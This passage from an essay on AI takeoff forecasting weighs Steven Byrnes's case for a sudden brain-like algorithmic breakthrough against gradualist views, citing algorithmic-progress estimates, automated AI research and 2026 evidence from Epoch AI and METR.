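Christiano usually argues against sudden jumps on the grounds that people don't leave such valuable opportunities unused for long. Byrnes agrees that sudden breakthroughs are rare when there is a lot of money to be made, but lists some exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat. These are weak parallels because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for them. The cortex is a better example because neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand it.

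He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He wrote that an idea can be hard to find even if it looks short and elegant afterwards. Valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, though AI may shorten that time now that it does original research in mathematics.

Most gains in deep learning have been small. In 2021 Yudkowsky used mixture-of-experts models as an example of a modest change in method that could make Cotra's forecast wrong, although he didn't expect them to succeed. They did succeed, but most estimates of the compute they save are between twofold and twentyfold, which forecasters could count as algorithmic progress. Even the switch to Transformers can be counted this way, as a gain of a few hundredfold at the largest scale. Forethought, however, takes the fact that past gains depended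 on scale as weak evidence that they are a poor guide to future ones.

Byrnes thinks the record of slow progress supports his view. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that post-Transformer improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He infers that researchers get close to the best version of any given method quite quickly. If so, a new method wouldn't need years of refinement either, especially if it could learn without huge data sets and each test took little compute. But Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models and doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. A tenfold gain would also matter a lot to a company short of chips, and an early brain-like system could easily start much further from its best version.

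### If automated researchers find it

The feedback loop between AI and AI research might produce the new method. Language models would first speed up ordinary research, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest they already do, and then discover the algorithm that replaces them. Takeoff would begin at a pace set by chips and training runs, then suddenly get faster.

Byrnes doubts this. He expects language models to remain useful tools, like a search engine or a programming library, rather than become independent researchers. He says that even if they did find the new algorithm, his main concern would still be what happened afterwards.

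AI has begun to improve algorithms. METR (2026) lists examples including AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, and AI-assisted entries in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR warns that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes. The AI systems were also working on problems that people had already defined, which is easier than finding a new way to learn.

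Whether automated researchers could find such an algorithm depends partly on how much compute they would need to recognise it. If Byrnes is right that it works on a gaming card, a laboratory could test millions of candidates on the chips it already has, and scarce compute would hardly limit the search. But if the algorithm's advantage appears only at large scale, scarce compute would limit the search as much as it limits other AI research.

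In either case, the data centres built for language models would become a hardware overhang much larger than the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Byrnes expects that when the first human-level AI exists, there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them at human speed.

### Signs in 2026

Byrnes's forecast is hard to test because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until at most two years before superintelligence. In 2025 he guessed that superintelligence was 5 to 25 years away, so the method might not look impressive before 2028. The lack of a rival to deep learning in 2026 is therefore hardly evidence against his forecast.

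His claim that language models will stall is easier to check, and so far it looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether straight or accelerating trends better predicted held-back results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. These models are a real change in training, but they build on language models and need even more compute. The trend that Cotra and Davidson relied on has continued through that change.

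Recent original proofs by language models also weaken one of Byrnes's reasons for expecting a stall. He wrote that the models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge, but original proofs go beyond that limit. He could still answer that a computer can check a proof, whereas most ambitious projects have no such test. METR's evidence of acceleration is indeed strongest for well-specified tasks.

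It would be strong evidence for Byrnes if a small group, using a few chips and no large body of human text, trained an AI from scratch to learn many unrelated skills. If the same idea first appeared inside a large company's language model and took years to become cheap, Greenblatt would look right. If a language model founded a company and took it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, that would count heavily against Byrnes, who says language models will never do this.
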